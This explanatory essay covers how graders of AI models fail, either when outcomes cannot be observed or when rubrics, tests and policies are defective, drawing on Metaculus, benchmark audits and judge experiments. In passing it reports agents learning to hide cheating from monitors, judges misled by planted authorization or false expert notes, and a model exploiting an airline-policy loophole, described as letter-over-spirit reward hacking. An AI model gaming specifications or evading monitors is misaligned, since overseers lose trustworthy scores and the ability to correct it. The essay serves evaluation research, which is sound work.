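# Unknowable Outcomes and Broken Specifications in Grading AI Behavior

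## Two reasons a grader may have no verdict

Developers train and test AI models by scoring what the models do. The scorer, called a grader, may be a person, a program that runs tests, or another AI model. A grader can be wrong, but it can also have no verdict to give, for two largely unrelated reasons. Sometimes the grader cannot find out what the model did or whether it worked. In other cases, what happened is clear, but the rule, test or rubric (a written list of criteria) that the grader has to apply does not settle the case.

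The *specification* is the task instructions, rubric, tests and rules of behavior that together define success. With an *unknowable outcome*, the specification would settle the verdict if the grader had the facts, but the part of the attempt that the grader can see doesn't establish them. With a *broken specification*, the grader has the facts, but the specification doesn't cover the case, contradicts itself or gives an unintended verdict. Either way, the grader has no verdict to record, and what it records instead matters because developers often use the same scores to train the model.

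### How scores train a model

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into three types. Code-based graders match text, run tests or check a database. They are fast and reproducible, but they tend to reject valid answers that don't fit the expected pattern. Model-based graders, typically a language model with a rubric, can handle open-ended work, but they cost more and may not give the same verdict twice. Human graders set the standard for the other two and are the most expensive. Much of the guide is about *agents*, models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. Graders can check both the record of an agent's steps and the state of the world afterwards, and the two may not match. For example, a flight-booking agent may end with a message that the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation.

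One attempt at a task, with all its steps and effects, is a *run*. To train on scores, developers let the model make several runs at the same task and compare them. The usual method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems and which *MetaResearcher* (2026) calls a "cornerstone" of training for agents. In the original experiment the model wrote 64 answers to each question. A *reward model*, which is a model trained to predict how good a response is, scored them all, and each score became an *advantage*:

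advantage = (score of this run − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread. A run has a positive advantage if it scored above its group's average and a negative one if it scored below (*OR Else*, 2026). Training then makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the better runs more likely and those of the worse runs less likely, within limits on how much a single update can change the model. When the grader uses a rubric, as in a setup *Focal Reward* (2026) describes, its judgments on the separate criteria are first combined into one score per run, and the advantage is computed from that score. Every token in a run has the same advantage, so if an agent takes thirty sensible steps and one doubtful one, training makes all of them more likely or all of them less likely.

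Because the average belongs to the group, the score of one run also changes what the model learns from the others. Suppose that a model makes four runs at a task. Two pass and score 1, one fails and scores 0, and the grader has no verdict on the fourth. The advantages then depend on what the developer does with the unsettled run (here with the standard deviation taken over the whole group; conventions differ):

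| Treatment of the unsettled run | Each passed run | Failed run | Unsettled run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as a pass (1) | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| Scored as a failure (0) | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Given half a mark (0.5) | +0.90 | −1.51 | −0.30 |
| Left out of the group | +0.71 | −1.41 | none |

Half a mark can penalize or reward an unsettled run, depending on the group's average, even though it looks neutral. In this group it is below the average of 0.625, so it makes the unsettled run less likely. It would be a reward in a group where most runs failed.

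The effect of a failing score also depends on the training method. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, an older approach, developers train only on the runs that passed, so failing a run has the same effect as omitting it. GRPO makes the model less likely to repeat failed runs. *DeepSeekMath* compared GRPO with a version of rejection sampling that draws fresh answers from the model as it trains. GRPO did better on two benchmarks, which the paper attributes to its ability to reinforce and penalize by different amounts. This ability is a drawback when verdicts are missing, because a zero meant only to exclude a run also discourages the behavior in it.

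Such zeros occur in practice. *VeriGraph* (2026) describes training agents to analyze data, with a judge model rating each submitted answer from 0 to 3. If the judge's reply is too malformed for the software to read, the software records a 0. The answer may have deserved a 3, but it receives the same score as a worthless one.

When every run in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero, as *RePO* (2025) points out, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. A task that no run passes may be too hard for the model, or its test may be faulty. The developer would want to keep the hard task but repair the faulty one. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that when all four runs wrongly failed, the most common cause was a mistake shared by the reference solution and the program that checked answers against it.

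### The refund agent

We will use a sample test from Anthropic's guide as an example throughout. A support agent must handle a frustrated customer's refund. It has to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of no more than 100 and send a confirmation. Afterwards, the database should list the ticket as resolved and the refund as processed. A language model also judges whether the agent was empathetic, explained the resolution clearly and based its reply on the company policy it had looked up. We add one rule, that the agent must check whether the order is eligible before it pays, and suppose the agent has paid out 60.

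In the first variant, *the unlogged check*, the payment and the agent's closing message are on record, but a logging fault has lost the steps in between. The policy is clear that a refund passes if the agent ran an eligibility check first and fails if it didn't, but the grader cannot tell whether the agent ran the check. The closing message may assure the customer that the order qualifies, but that is only the agent's word. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) warns against relying on an agent's own account, because models trained against a monitor that reads their reasoning can learn to hide evidence of cheating.

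In the second variant, *the unforeseen customer*, the log is complete. The agent looked up the order, confirmed that it was recent and the item unused, read the policy, and refunded the person who asked. That person had received the item as a gift. The policy refers only to buyers, and whoever wrote it never considered people who return presents. A grader therefore can't determine whether the refund was correct, even by reviewing the whole conversation.

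A recovered log would show whether the agent made the unlogged check, but someone with authority over the policy would have to decide the case of the unforeseen customer. An automated grader might miss both problems and return verdicts that no one chose for such cases. A program that searches the log for a required eligibility check would not find one in the damaged record, so it would fail an agent that may have done everything right. In the gift case, the same program would find the right steps, an amount under the limit and a processed refund, so it would return a pass even though the policy has no rule for that case.

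### How Metaculus separated the two

Forecasters have dealt with this problem for years. On the website Metaculus, people give probabilities for future events and receive scores once the answers are known. Each question has written resolution criteria, which an administrator applies to what happened to "resolve" the question. The administrator thus grades against a specification, though the result is a score for human forecasters and not a change to a model. For a long time, administrators labeled every question they could not otherwise resolve "Ambiguous". In April 2023 the site added a second label, "Annulled".

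As of November 2026, Metaculus' *FAQ* reserves Ambiguous for questions "where reality is not clear", because reports conflict or because the available material doesn't cover the point. One such question asked whether Russian troops would enter Kyiv before December 31, 2022, with a threshold of 100 soldiers. Metaculus thought the number had probably been reached but found no clear evidence. Another asked for the average cost of a ransomware kit in 2022. The question's author expected to find the figure in a Microsoft report, but that year's report no longer included it, and a search for other sources turned up nothing.

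Metaculus uses the label Annulled when, in the words of its FAQ, "reality is clear but the question is not". A question about when a fusion reactor would reach ignition did not define ignition, which researchers define differently depending on the fusion method and on what they count as energy going in and coming out. The criteria for a question about whether Russia would order a general mobilization did not properly cover the partial mobilization that Russia then ordered. There was little doubt about the events in either case. Both questions predate the Annulled label, so Metaculus resolved them as Ambiguous. The site also annuls questions whose unstated assumptions turn out to be false.

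Metaculus labels Ambiguous and Annulled questions differently, but neither kind counts toward anyone's score. Its FAQ gives fairness as the reason and compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers reasonably understand a question in different ways, one of them will get a poor score through no fault of their own.

Withholding the score still affects behavior. After the confused events of February 2022, the Kyiv question could resolve only as Yes or Ambiguous. Anyone who saw this could confidently predict Yes at no risk, and Metaculus closed the question before the end of the year. A similar problem arose with a question on whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million. A news report could establish a Yes, but establishing a No would have required searching the whole industry. Metaculus says it should annul such questions even when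 the event occurs, because forecasters would otherwise learn to lean toward Yes.

The FAQ does not always apply the labels as it defines them. An older passage on yes-or-no questions still has underspecified questions resolving as Ambiguous, which contradicts the newer definition. Elsewhere the FAQ mentions a question on whether Facebook would introduce a certain feature, which Facebook had already introduced before the question opened. The question "resolved ambiguously", although the facts were clear and the flaw was in the question. Lost sources are harder to classify. The ransomware question appears as a model case of Ambiguous, yet the general policy is that when a source disappears, administrators will try to find an equivalent or "may annul the question". Both treatments make some sense, because a fact is missing if the question was about the true cost of a ransomware kit, but if it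 was about the number in Microsoft's report, no such number existed and the question did not provide for that.

Using one label for both problems can change an estimate of question quality. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions and later resolve them. An expert forecaster checked a random 100 of the results, and three needed annulment. For one, a US government shutdown had halted data collection. For the other two, the sources that the question allowed did not publish the data. Bosse and colleagues note that the shutdown was not a fault in the question, but they still count all three when they estimate that about 3.9 percent of their questions require annulment. The same calculation with only the two flawed questions gives 2.9 percent. The difference is due entirely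 to the shared label, though it is small compared with the uncertainty in a sample of 100.

The automated graders in that study could annul questions they judged unresolvable, but they annulled only five of 1,499. Three agents built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question, and on their own they would have annulled none. All five annulments came from Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers used when the Gemini agents disagreed. The system annulled one of the three questions that the expert annulled.

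### Label, score and next step

Metaculus's change separates decisions that are easy to confuse. When a grader has no verdict, a developer has to decide what label to record, what score to give, and what to do next, and one decision doesn't determine the others. The unlogged check and the unforeseen customer could have different labels but the same effect on training, just as Ambiguous and Annulled questions have the same effect on a forecaster's record. Whether they should have the same effect is harder to decide for a model in training than for a forecaster, because each row of the table above pushes the model in a different direction.

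The two cases differ most plainly in the next step. For the unlogged check, the next step is to look for evidence elsewhere, such as in the order database's access records, and to repair the logging before the next batch of runs. Metaculus's administrators do much the same when they look for an equivalent source. For the unforeseen customer, someone has to decide about gifts and write the decision into the policy. Anthropic's guide offers a test for whether a policy needs such a rewrite, which is that two experts in the field, working independently, should reach the same verdict on a task. Metaculus advises its question writers to consider in advance how their criteria would apply if something unexpected happened. For its most important questions, it can also name a Resolution Council, a person or group whose reading of the criteria is final.

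All of this takes time. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and the expert in the study by Bosse and colleagues needed 13 minutes per question on average, with AI assistance. For training, *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions with 64 answers to each, so a single pass would produce some nine million answers. If one in a hundred were unsettled and each took 13 minutes to sort out, sorting them all out would take roughly 20,000 hours. At that volume, most unsettled runs will get whatever score the software assigns by default, without human review.

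## Outcomes the grader cannot find out

In the unlogged check, an agent that confirmed the order was eligible before it paid could leave the same record as one that paid without checking. In every unknowable outcome, two runs deserve different verdicts but are identical in the grader's *view*, the part of a run that it can see.

Let V(a) be the view of run a. The outcome of a is unknowable to a grader if some other possible run b has V(b) = V(a) but a different correct verdict. Suppose the grader gives a failing verdict to runs with this view with probability p. It is right about the bad run with probability p and about the good run with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so the grader's average accuracy across the pair is 50%. A larger model or a better prompt can change p but not the sum, and the same limit applies to a human rater who sees only the reply.

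The grader may still be right most of the time. If nine in ten agents that leave such a record ran the check, a grader that passes them all is right 90 percent of the time, but it also passes every agent that skipped the check. Its accuracy comes from how agents usually behave, not from anything in the run being graded. Real logs are rarely identical, but the definition still applies if the differences, such as the wording of a greeting, have no bearing on the verdict.

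Whether an outcome is unknowable also depends on the question. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) simulated agents that had to update a particular record. They planted an error at one step that later caused the agent to change the wrong record, and they paired faulty runs that ended in the same visible failure but had the error at different steps. Given reduced logs of the kind common logging standards support, five recent models detected nearly every failure but found the step that caused it at most 0.5 percent of the time. When Zhu and Pu removed only the entries that showed which record reference the agent had chosen, the two logs in each pair became identical, and all five models scored zero at finding the step.

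The models often named a cause when the log could not establish one, although they had been instructed to report insufficient evidence in such cases. None did so when the log was sparse, but when it was detailed and still undecidable, Claude Opus 5 named a single cause in 12.5 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4 percent, GPT-5.5 in 87.5 percent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. The models apparently mistook a long log for sufficient evidence, even when the decisive entry was missing.

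A weak grader is a different problem, because it overlooks evidence it has, and a better grader with the same evidence would get the case right. The two problems are sometimes hard to tell apart because designers can build a grader that ignores some of the available evidence. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a detector that searches a model's solutions to math problems for internal signs of error, such as false equations or unexplained numbers. In 67.1 percent of the failed solutions, every equation was true. The detector flagged 12 percent of the solutions that correctly carried out a wrong plan, compared with 18.3 percent of the correct solutions. One failed solution multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, a step the problem didn't call for. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal this mistake, but a grader that solved the problem independently could catch it.

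### Where the evidence went

Often the evidence exists but the grader didn't receive it. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026) examined 216 failed agent runs and found a failure in the final answer in 43.1 percent. The linked record of tool calls and results added information about the failure in 93.5 percent. Effort helps most in these cases, because someone only has to give the grader the record or let it look for the evidence.

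In other cases nobody recorded the evidence. *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026) studied agents that repair security flaws in software and tried to identify the turn at which each failed repair went wrong. Repeated and independent assessments agreed least when the log kept only the final state of the agent's work. Runs with several edits were harder to diagnose even when the log kept every version, so missing versions were only part of the reason. A later search helps only if the event left a second trace, as the eligibility check might have done in the order database's access records. Better logging will help only with later batches, and rerunning the agent may not repeat what happened in the original run.

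Sometimes the outcome has not occurred yet when the grader checks for it. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) had a judge model inspect computers on which an agent had done something harmful. In one keylogging case, the effect had not yet appeared when the judge looked, so only a later inspection could have found it. A judge that also had the record of the agent's actions did recognize the harm, so a grader can sometimes predict an outcome it cannot wait for. Waiting is easy for a single evaluation but awkward in training, where the next update can't happen without a score.

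Reasons and intentions are the hardest to recover. In eight of the ten harms caught only by a judge reading the agent's record, the agent had gone along with a harmful instruction without changing anything on the computer, so the evidence was only in the record. Suppose, however, that a policy required agents to grant refunds because customers are entitled to them, rather than to end the conversation quickly. Agents with either motive might make the same lookups, pay the same amount and write the same message. This doesn't matter if the specification covers only actions. If it covers motives, inspecting the run further won't settle the matter, and the grader has to observe the model in situations where the two motives lead to different actions. Even then, the evidence is about the model's general tendencies, not its motive for this particular refund.

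Such tests are less informative if the model suspects it is being tested, because it may then be behaving well in response to the test. The UK AI Security Institute, which examines models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its tests indicate a weakening in several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system.

### The trajectory-judge experiment

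A grader can produce respectable scores on runs it cannot tell apart. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated support desk much like the refund agent's. Its written procedure is to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, then refund or escalate, and reply. A script followed the procedure correctly in 100 runs. Mohammadi made another 300, 50 for each of six kinds of fault, by changing one step of a correct run and replaying the result. All 400 labels were therefore known, and each faulty run had a correct original. The simulated payment system, like many real ones, paid out even if the agent had not checked eligibility.

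Four of the faults left the final reply unchanged. In these, the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy, requested the policy for a product that doesn't exist, paid without checking eligibility, or refunded the wrong amount. In the other two, the agent stopped early and sent a holding message, or added an invented promise to its reply.

The main judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small open model. One setup gave it only the customer's request and the final reply, while the other gave it every step and told it to check each one. The "gap" columns below show the difference, in percentage points, between how often it flagged faulty runs and how often it flagged their clean originals.

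| Runs | Reply only: flagged | Reply only: gap | Every step: flagged | Every step: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four faults with the reply unchanged (200 runs) | 34–76%, by fault | 0 | 100% | +100 |
| Early stop (50 runs) | 100% | +66 | 96% | +96 |
| Invented promise (50 runs) | 50% | +16 | 18% | +18 |
| Clean runs (100 runs) | 33% | – | 0% | – |

A judge's *recall* is the share of faulty runs that it flags. The reply-only judge had a recall of 76 percent, but it flagged the clean originals just as often because it received the same text both times. In all 151 such pairs for which it had judged both runs, its verdict, stated confidence and explanation were identical. Recall does not show this because it counts only faulty runs. The problem was obvious with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall was 99 percent, but it could not tell faulty runs from clean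 ones.

Comparing recall with the overall false alarm rate, the usual safeguard, would also have been misleading. The reply-only judge flagged 61 percent of all faulty runs and 33 percent of clean ones, but part of that 28-point difference arose because it tended to flag replies that announced refunds. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds and none of the 50 correct escalations in which the refund window had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. The faulty runs included more refunds than the clean ones because faults such as paying without a check can occur only where there is a payment. The difference shrank to 16 points when the faulty runs were compared with their own originals, and all of it came from the two faults that changed the reply. When Mohammadi reran the test on a newer version of the software that served the model, recall on the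 other four faults fell to between 20 and 26 percent, and the gap between those runs and their originals was still zero.

When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that had been invisible in the reply and none of the 100 clean runs. With so few clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent. Mohammadi then varied the view and the instructions separately. Telling the judge to check each step without showing it the steps did not help it catch these faults. When it saw the steps and was told to judge only the reply, it still flagged every missing eligibility check and wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 requests for a nonexistent product's policy and 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent never read the policy.

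The invented promises are a case of a weak grader. One reply claimed that the agent had also canceled a subscription, which no step in the log mentions. The step-checking judge had both the reply and the log, but it passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Of the four invented sentences, the judge caught one all 8 times it appeared and the other three once in 42 runs. A majority vote over three attempts tripled the cost without a measurable gain, because the attempts mostly made the same mistakes.

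The zero for unchanged replies follows from the definition, so it applies to any judge, however capable, that sees only the request and the reply. The other figures come from one simulated desk, two small models and faults planted one at a time. In 60 further runs, Qwen2.5 14B acted as the agent. Automatic checks found 13 failures, all early stops. The step-checking judge caught 6 of them, a far lower rate than for the planted early stops.

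### Graders that gather evidence

The step-checking judge still depended on the record it was given. The main way to reach evidence outside that record is to give the judge its own tools. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators that read files, query databases, rerun code or consult live web pages before reaching a verdict. Such a judge could check whether the reservation exists instead of trusting a flight-booking agent's closing message.

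In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much tools help a judge, using 516 agent runs covering 155 tasks in web search, file and database work, and office software. For the last two groups, they restored the final state of the environment so that the judge could inspect it. They scored judges by F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false positives, on a scale of 0 to 100. Tools raised GPT-5-mini from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64 to 77. Raising the limit on interaction with the environment also helped, most when the limit was low. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5-mini scored 76 at medium effort and 74 at high.

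Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 without tools, more than GPT-5-mini scored with tools at low effort. This suggests that many of the records already contained enough evidence for a stronger model, and that the tools partly made up for weak reading. The tasks also favored inspection, because Shi and colleagues removed ambiguous database and file tasks and kept only office tasks whose final state was reproducible and whose success a judge could verify from visible changes. The scores therefore measure how well judges use available evidence, but not how often inspection would settle a case in ordinary work.

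Setia and colleagues compared the two sources of evidence directly, with the same model and definition of harm throughout. One judge read the agent's record, another had read-only access to the computer or website the agent had worked on, and a third had both. The first two both returned verdicts on 127 runs in which harm had occurred:

| Which judge caught the harm | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 66 |
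| Only the judge inspecting the environment | 33 |
| Only the judge reading the record | 10 |
| Neither | 18 |

The judge that read the record caught 60 percent of the harms, and the judge that inspected the environment caught 78 percent. Flagging a run whenever either judge did would catch 86 percent, but would also raise more false alarms. In the one dataset with many harmless runs, the combination wrongly flagged 15 of 86, compared with 6 for the record-reading judge alone. The inspecting judge also gave no verdict on 26 of 75 browser runs.

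In that same dataset, a single judge given both sources caught 69 percent of the harms, while two separate verdicts combined caught 77 percent. With the record of what happened, the single judge also investigated less, making 12.6 tool calls per run compared with 24.1 for the judge without the record.

Inspection with the cheaper of the two models tested cost about 3.6 cents and took two and a half minutes per run. At that price, inspecting the nine million answers in a single pass of *DeepSeekMath*'s training would cost roughly $330,000. Setia and colleagues recommend a cheaper approach in which the judge is run once over a set of tasks to find the harms that the existing automatic checks miss, and new checks are then written for them.

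### Evidence the agent controls

An agent under review writes part of its own record, including its explanations and closing message, and chooses the tool calls that the log preserves. Setia and colleagues tested how much the language of the record could sway a judge. Their agents ran identical commands with identical results, while the wording of the task changed. When the task asked the agent to confirm its compliance, the judge reading the record caught the harm in 4 of 6 runs. When the task also stated that the action was authorized, that judge caught it in 1 of 6. The judge inspecting the environment caught all 6 in both conditions. Six runs per condition are too few to rule out chance, and longer reports from the agent did not lower detection when the task lacked the authorization. Reassurance from whoever wrote the task seems to have misled the judge more than the agent's own account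 did.

Inspecting the environment is a safeguard only where the agent couldn't have written the evidence itself. If the refund agent can mark tickets as resolved, then a "resolved" status in the database is another claim by the agent. The payment provider's ledger, which the agent can't edit, would be better evidence that the customer got the money.

A judge that finds out the outcome may still give a verdict that contradicts it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave judges with tools a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five datasets, the judges reversed up to 40 percent of the verdicts that had been correct without the note. In one example, the judge confirmed that an agent had migrated all 200 rows of a database, then failed the run in deference to the expert. In 67 to 75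 percent of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models in the study, the judge likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it.

### When the camera misses the result

Many graders of robot behavior work from video, which may not show enough to judge the task. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 such graders, including general-purpose models, on 1,117 videos of real robots. Up to three cameras filmed each attempt, and annotators labeled whether each view showed enough to judge the task. More than a third of the single views did not show enough.

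Liang and colleagues had footage of the same attempt from several cameras, so they could change the view without changing what happened. When the decisive part was hidden, nearly every evaluator became worse at telling whether the task was advancing or slipping back. RynnValue-8B's score, for example, fell from 0.57 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the video showed none of the task, most evaluators that compared two frames at a time still reported progress.

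None of the 27 could report that the evidence was insufficient, unlike a judge whose rubric includes an "Unknown" option. General-purpose models that watched a whole sequence sensibly held their scores nearly constant when the task was out of sight, but the test counted this as an error because it compared their scores with a state they could not see. Liang and colleagues argue that an unseen state is neither a success nor a failure and needs its own output and score.

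Extra cameras solved much of the problem for evaluators designed to use them. All five evaluators with separate inputs for each camera did better with a poor main view plus two other views than with a good view alone. A sixth, which received the views tiled into a single image, did not improve. Where no camera had captured an effect, the annotators could not determine it either, so Liang and colleagues left it unresolved and excluded it from the scores that depended on the task's state.

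## Specifications that do not settle the case

In the case of the unforeseen customer, the grader knows everything the agent did but has no rule about gifts, so a fuller log would not help. A specification is broken if, even when the facts are known, it gives no verdict, conflicting verdicts, or a verdict its writers did not intend.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a task with automatic tests as valid if the solutions that satisfy its instruction are exactly those that pass its tests. The tests are too strict if they reject a solution that satisfies the instruction, and too loose if they accept one that doesn't. One task can have both faults. The definition assumes that every solution either satisfies the instruction or doesn't, which isn't true if the instruction doesn't address the point in dispute. A task can also meet the definition even though neither the instruction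 nor the tests express what the task's author wanted.

### Five kinds of defect

The specification in the gift case omits a needed detail, and so do some tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which agents do customer service for a shop and an airline. *SABER* (2025), which re-audited the benchmark, mentions shop tasks with instructions such as "pay with the credit card" for a customer with several cards on file. Charging any of them follows the instruction, so if the answer key lists one particular card, whether the agent passes depends on luck.

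A specification can also contradict itself, with two parts giving different answers. Several tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. According to Anthropic's guide to evaluations, models that followed the instructions therefore scored worse than models that ignored the stated goal.

Tests can also be stricter than the instruction. One task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of changes to real open-source software, asked for a change to make a diagram-drawing program use type annotations in code. The original developer wrote a helper function called `get_annotation` for this change, and the tests load it by that name, which does not appear in the task. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many valid solutions therefore crash before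 the tests check anything.

Tests that cover only part of the intended behavior can pass bad work. Dan and colleagues found a task that required a new cache, which stores data a program will need again, but the tests covered only error handling. A cache that never stored or retrieved any data would have passed.

Sometimes the person who wrote a task assumed something false about the world. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work, has a task about a machine's battery percentage. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that the folder that should list the machine's power supplies was empty. No agent could do the task as written, even if its wording and checker had no faults.

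The kinds overlap. The `get_annotation` test is too strict only because the instruction doesn't give the name, so an auditor could blame either the test or the instruction. OpenAI has done both. In February 2026 it called tests for functionality that a task doesn't mention "wide" tests, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published that July, renamed the category "underspecified prompts". The choice affects the repair. Dan and colleagues corrected instructions and never altered a test to match one, because a weaker test would change what the benchmark measures. They removed a task if stating the missing requirement would have given the solution away.

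### Hard tasks and broken ones

A task that every model fails may be hard or broken. Anthropic advises that a task is usually broken if a leading model fails it on every one of many attempts. One task in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark, asked for a scan of the applications installed on a Mac. When the program could not read an application's name, the hidden test required "Sample", but agents that followed the instruction reported "Sample.app". No setup had solved this task, but once the instruction mentioned removing the ".app" suffix, all five systems that Dan and colleagues tried solved it.

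A more capable agent will do better on a hard task by reasoning better or knowing more, but it will do better on a task with a broken specification only by guessing what the task's author left out. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, applied a similar rule when they searched 54 benchmarks for tasks worth keeping. They required the difficulty to come from sources such as reasoning, expertise or long sequences of work. They rejected tasks on which models repeatedly had the right idea but failed over unstated details, such as the number of decimal places or the exact wording of an error message.

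The researchers started with 6,627 tasks and kept the 1,311 on which three leading models had succeeded in at most a third of 18 attempts. Of these, 82 remained after an AI auditor and human reviewers had examined them and reviewers had repaired some of the survivors. About a third of the hardest candidates were broken. This rate applies to tasks that models mostly fail, where defects are likely to be more common, and not to benchmarks in general.

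An instruction can be sound without covering every detail. OpenAI distinguishes ordinary ambiguity, which an engineer can often resolve by studying nearby code and the project's conventions, from requirements that nobody could reasonably infer. The distinction is sensible, but where the line falls depends on the engineer, because a newcomer may miss a convention that is obvious to a maintainer.

A pass also does not prove that a task is sound. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it had learned about the parameter in training, from the software's release history.

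There is better evidence that a task is merely hard when experts have checked its specification and some systems solve it while others don't. Dan and colleagues collected 51 such tasks, each of which at least two of five model families had failed. For each task, the reference solution passes, and so did at least one of their own runs. The weakest system they tested solved 52.9 percent of the tasks and the strongest 98.0 percent.

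### The airline loophole

In a disputed case from the airline section of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings, and the benchmark expects the agent to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 instead noticed a clause that Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* quotes: "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights." The model planned to upgrade the customer to a higher cabin and then change the flights, which the policy allows for higher cabins. The customer would pay more but could travel on the desired day. The benchmark scored this as a failure.

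The grader had all the facts here, but the policy has at least three plausible readings. On a step-by-step reading, the policy permitted each action when the agent took it, so the run should pass and the answer key is wrong. Anthropic took this view when it launched the model, calling the solution legitimate. Under this reading, the ban on changes doesn't stop anyone who pays for an upgrade. An airline might accept that, since it collects the difference in fare. However, the agent could move the customer back to basic economy afterwards, and the ban would then have little effect.

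If the purpose of the policy counts, the run should fail, because the airline did not want basic economy passengers to change flights and the agent found a way around that. In that case, the answer key is right and the policy's wording needs fixing. Anthropic comes closer to this view in the model's system card, a technical report published with its release. The card describes the behavior as a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions. It also describes a second loophole, in which the model canceled a booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification".

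The quoted clause is ambiguous. "Without changing the flights" may describe what a cabin change is, or it may be a condition that only passengers who keep their flights can change cabin. If it is a condition, the plan broke the letter of the policy too, and the model misread the clause. The model noted in its reasoning that the customer wanted to change the flights and not just the cabin, but it treated the upgrade and the flight change as separate transactions.

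Someone could ask whoever wrote the policy which reading they meant, but the answer would add to the specification without adding to what anyone knows about the run. When Anthropic reworded the policy to explicitly rule out every path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that the model had been following the rules as it read them and would have obeyed a clear ban.

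Anthropic's guide correctly calls the upgrade a better solution for the user, but the agent works for the airline, and that doesn't settle what the airline was entitled to expect. The launch announcement acknowledges that in other settings, clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking, which means getting a high score without serving the purpose of the task.

The defects also affected comparisons between models. Anthropic corrected the airline section to address the loopholes and several other faults. Opus 4.5 scored 70.1 percent on the original and 87.8 percent on the corrected version, while the older Sonnet 4.5 scored 70 and 77.4 percent. An unknown part of the new 10.4-point gap comes from the other corrections. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of systems that translate questions into database queries, where correcting the questions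 and reference answers could change the ranking of methods.

Other developers have handled the airline tasks differently. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench, part of a public leaderboard for agents, keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks. Its reasons for excluding the others include answer keys that cancel flights the policy forbids canceling, and requested actions that are impossible because the dates have already passed. τ³-bench, the next version, changed 29 of the 50 tasks, including all seven in which *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) had independently found a loophole or conflict in the policy.

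Those changes affected only the simulated customers' instructions and the expected actions, and left the policy as it was. One task now permits a workaround that another task, under the same clause, requires the agent to refuse. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* objects that the changes protect seven tasks but leave the clause just as ambiguous for the next one. A clearer clause would help a grader with new cases more than seven corrected answers would.

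### Three audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench and its successors take their tasks from the history of real software projects. In SWE-bench, the model receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. Developers wrote those tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the model never sees, so mismatches between the description and the tests are common.

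OpenAI had already tried to remove them. For SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had reviewed 138 of these again, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked any fault they found. The review found material faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems. In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details, as with `get_annotation`. In 18.8 percent, they checked functionality that the description left out. One such task described a single error in a mathematical function, but the original fix had corrected three, so models that fixed only the described error failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1 percent had miscellaneous faults.

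The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 audited problems. It can't be extended to the whole benchmark, since models often fail a problem because it is faulty. The audit found 82 faulty problems, which is 16.4 percent of the 500. That is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other 362, and problems that o3 passed reliably could still have tests that are too loose.

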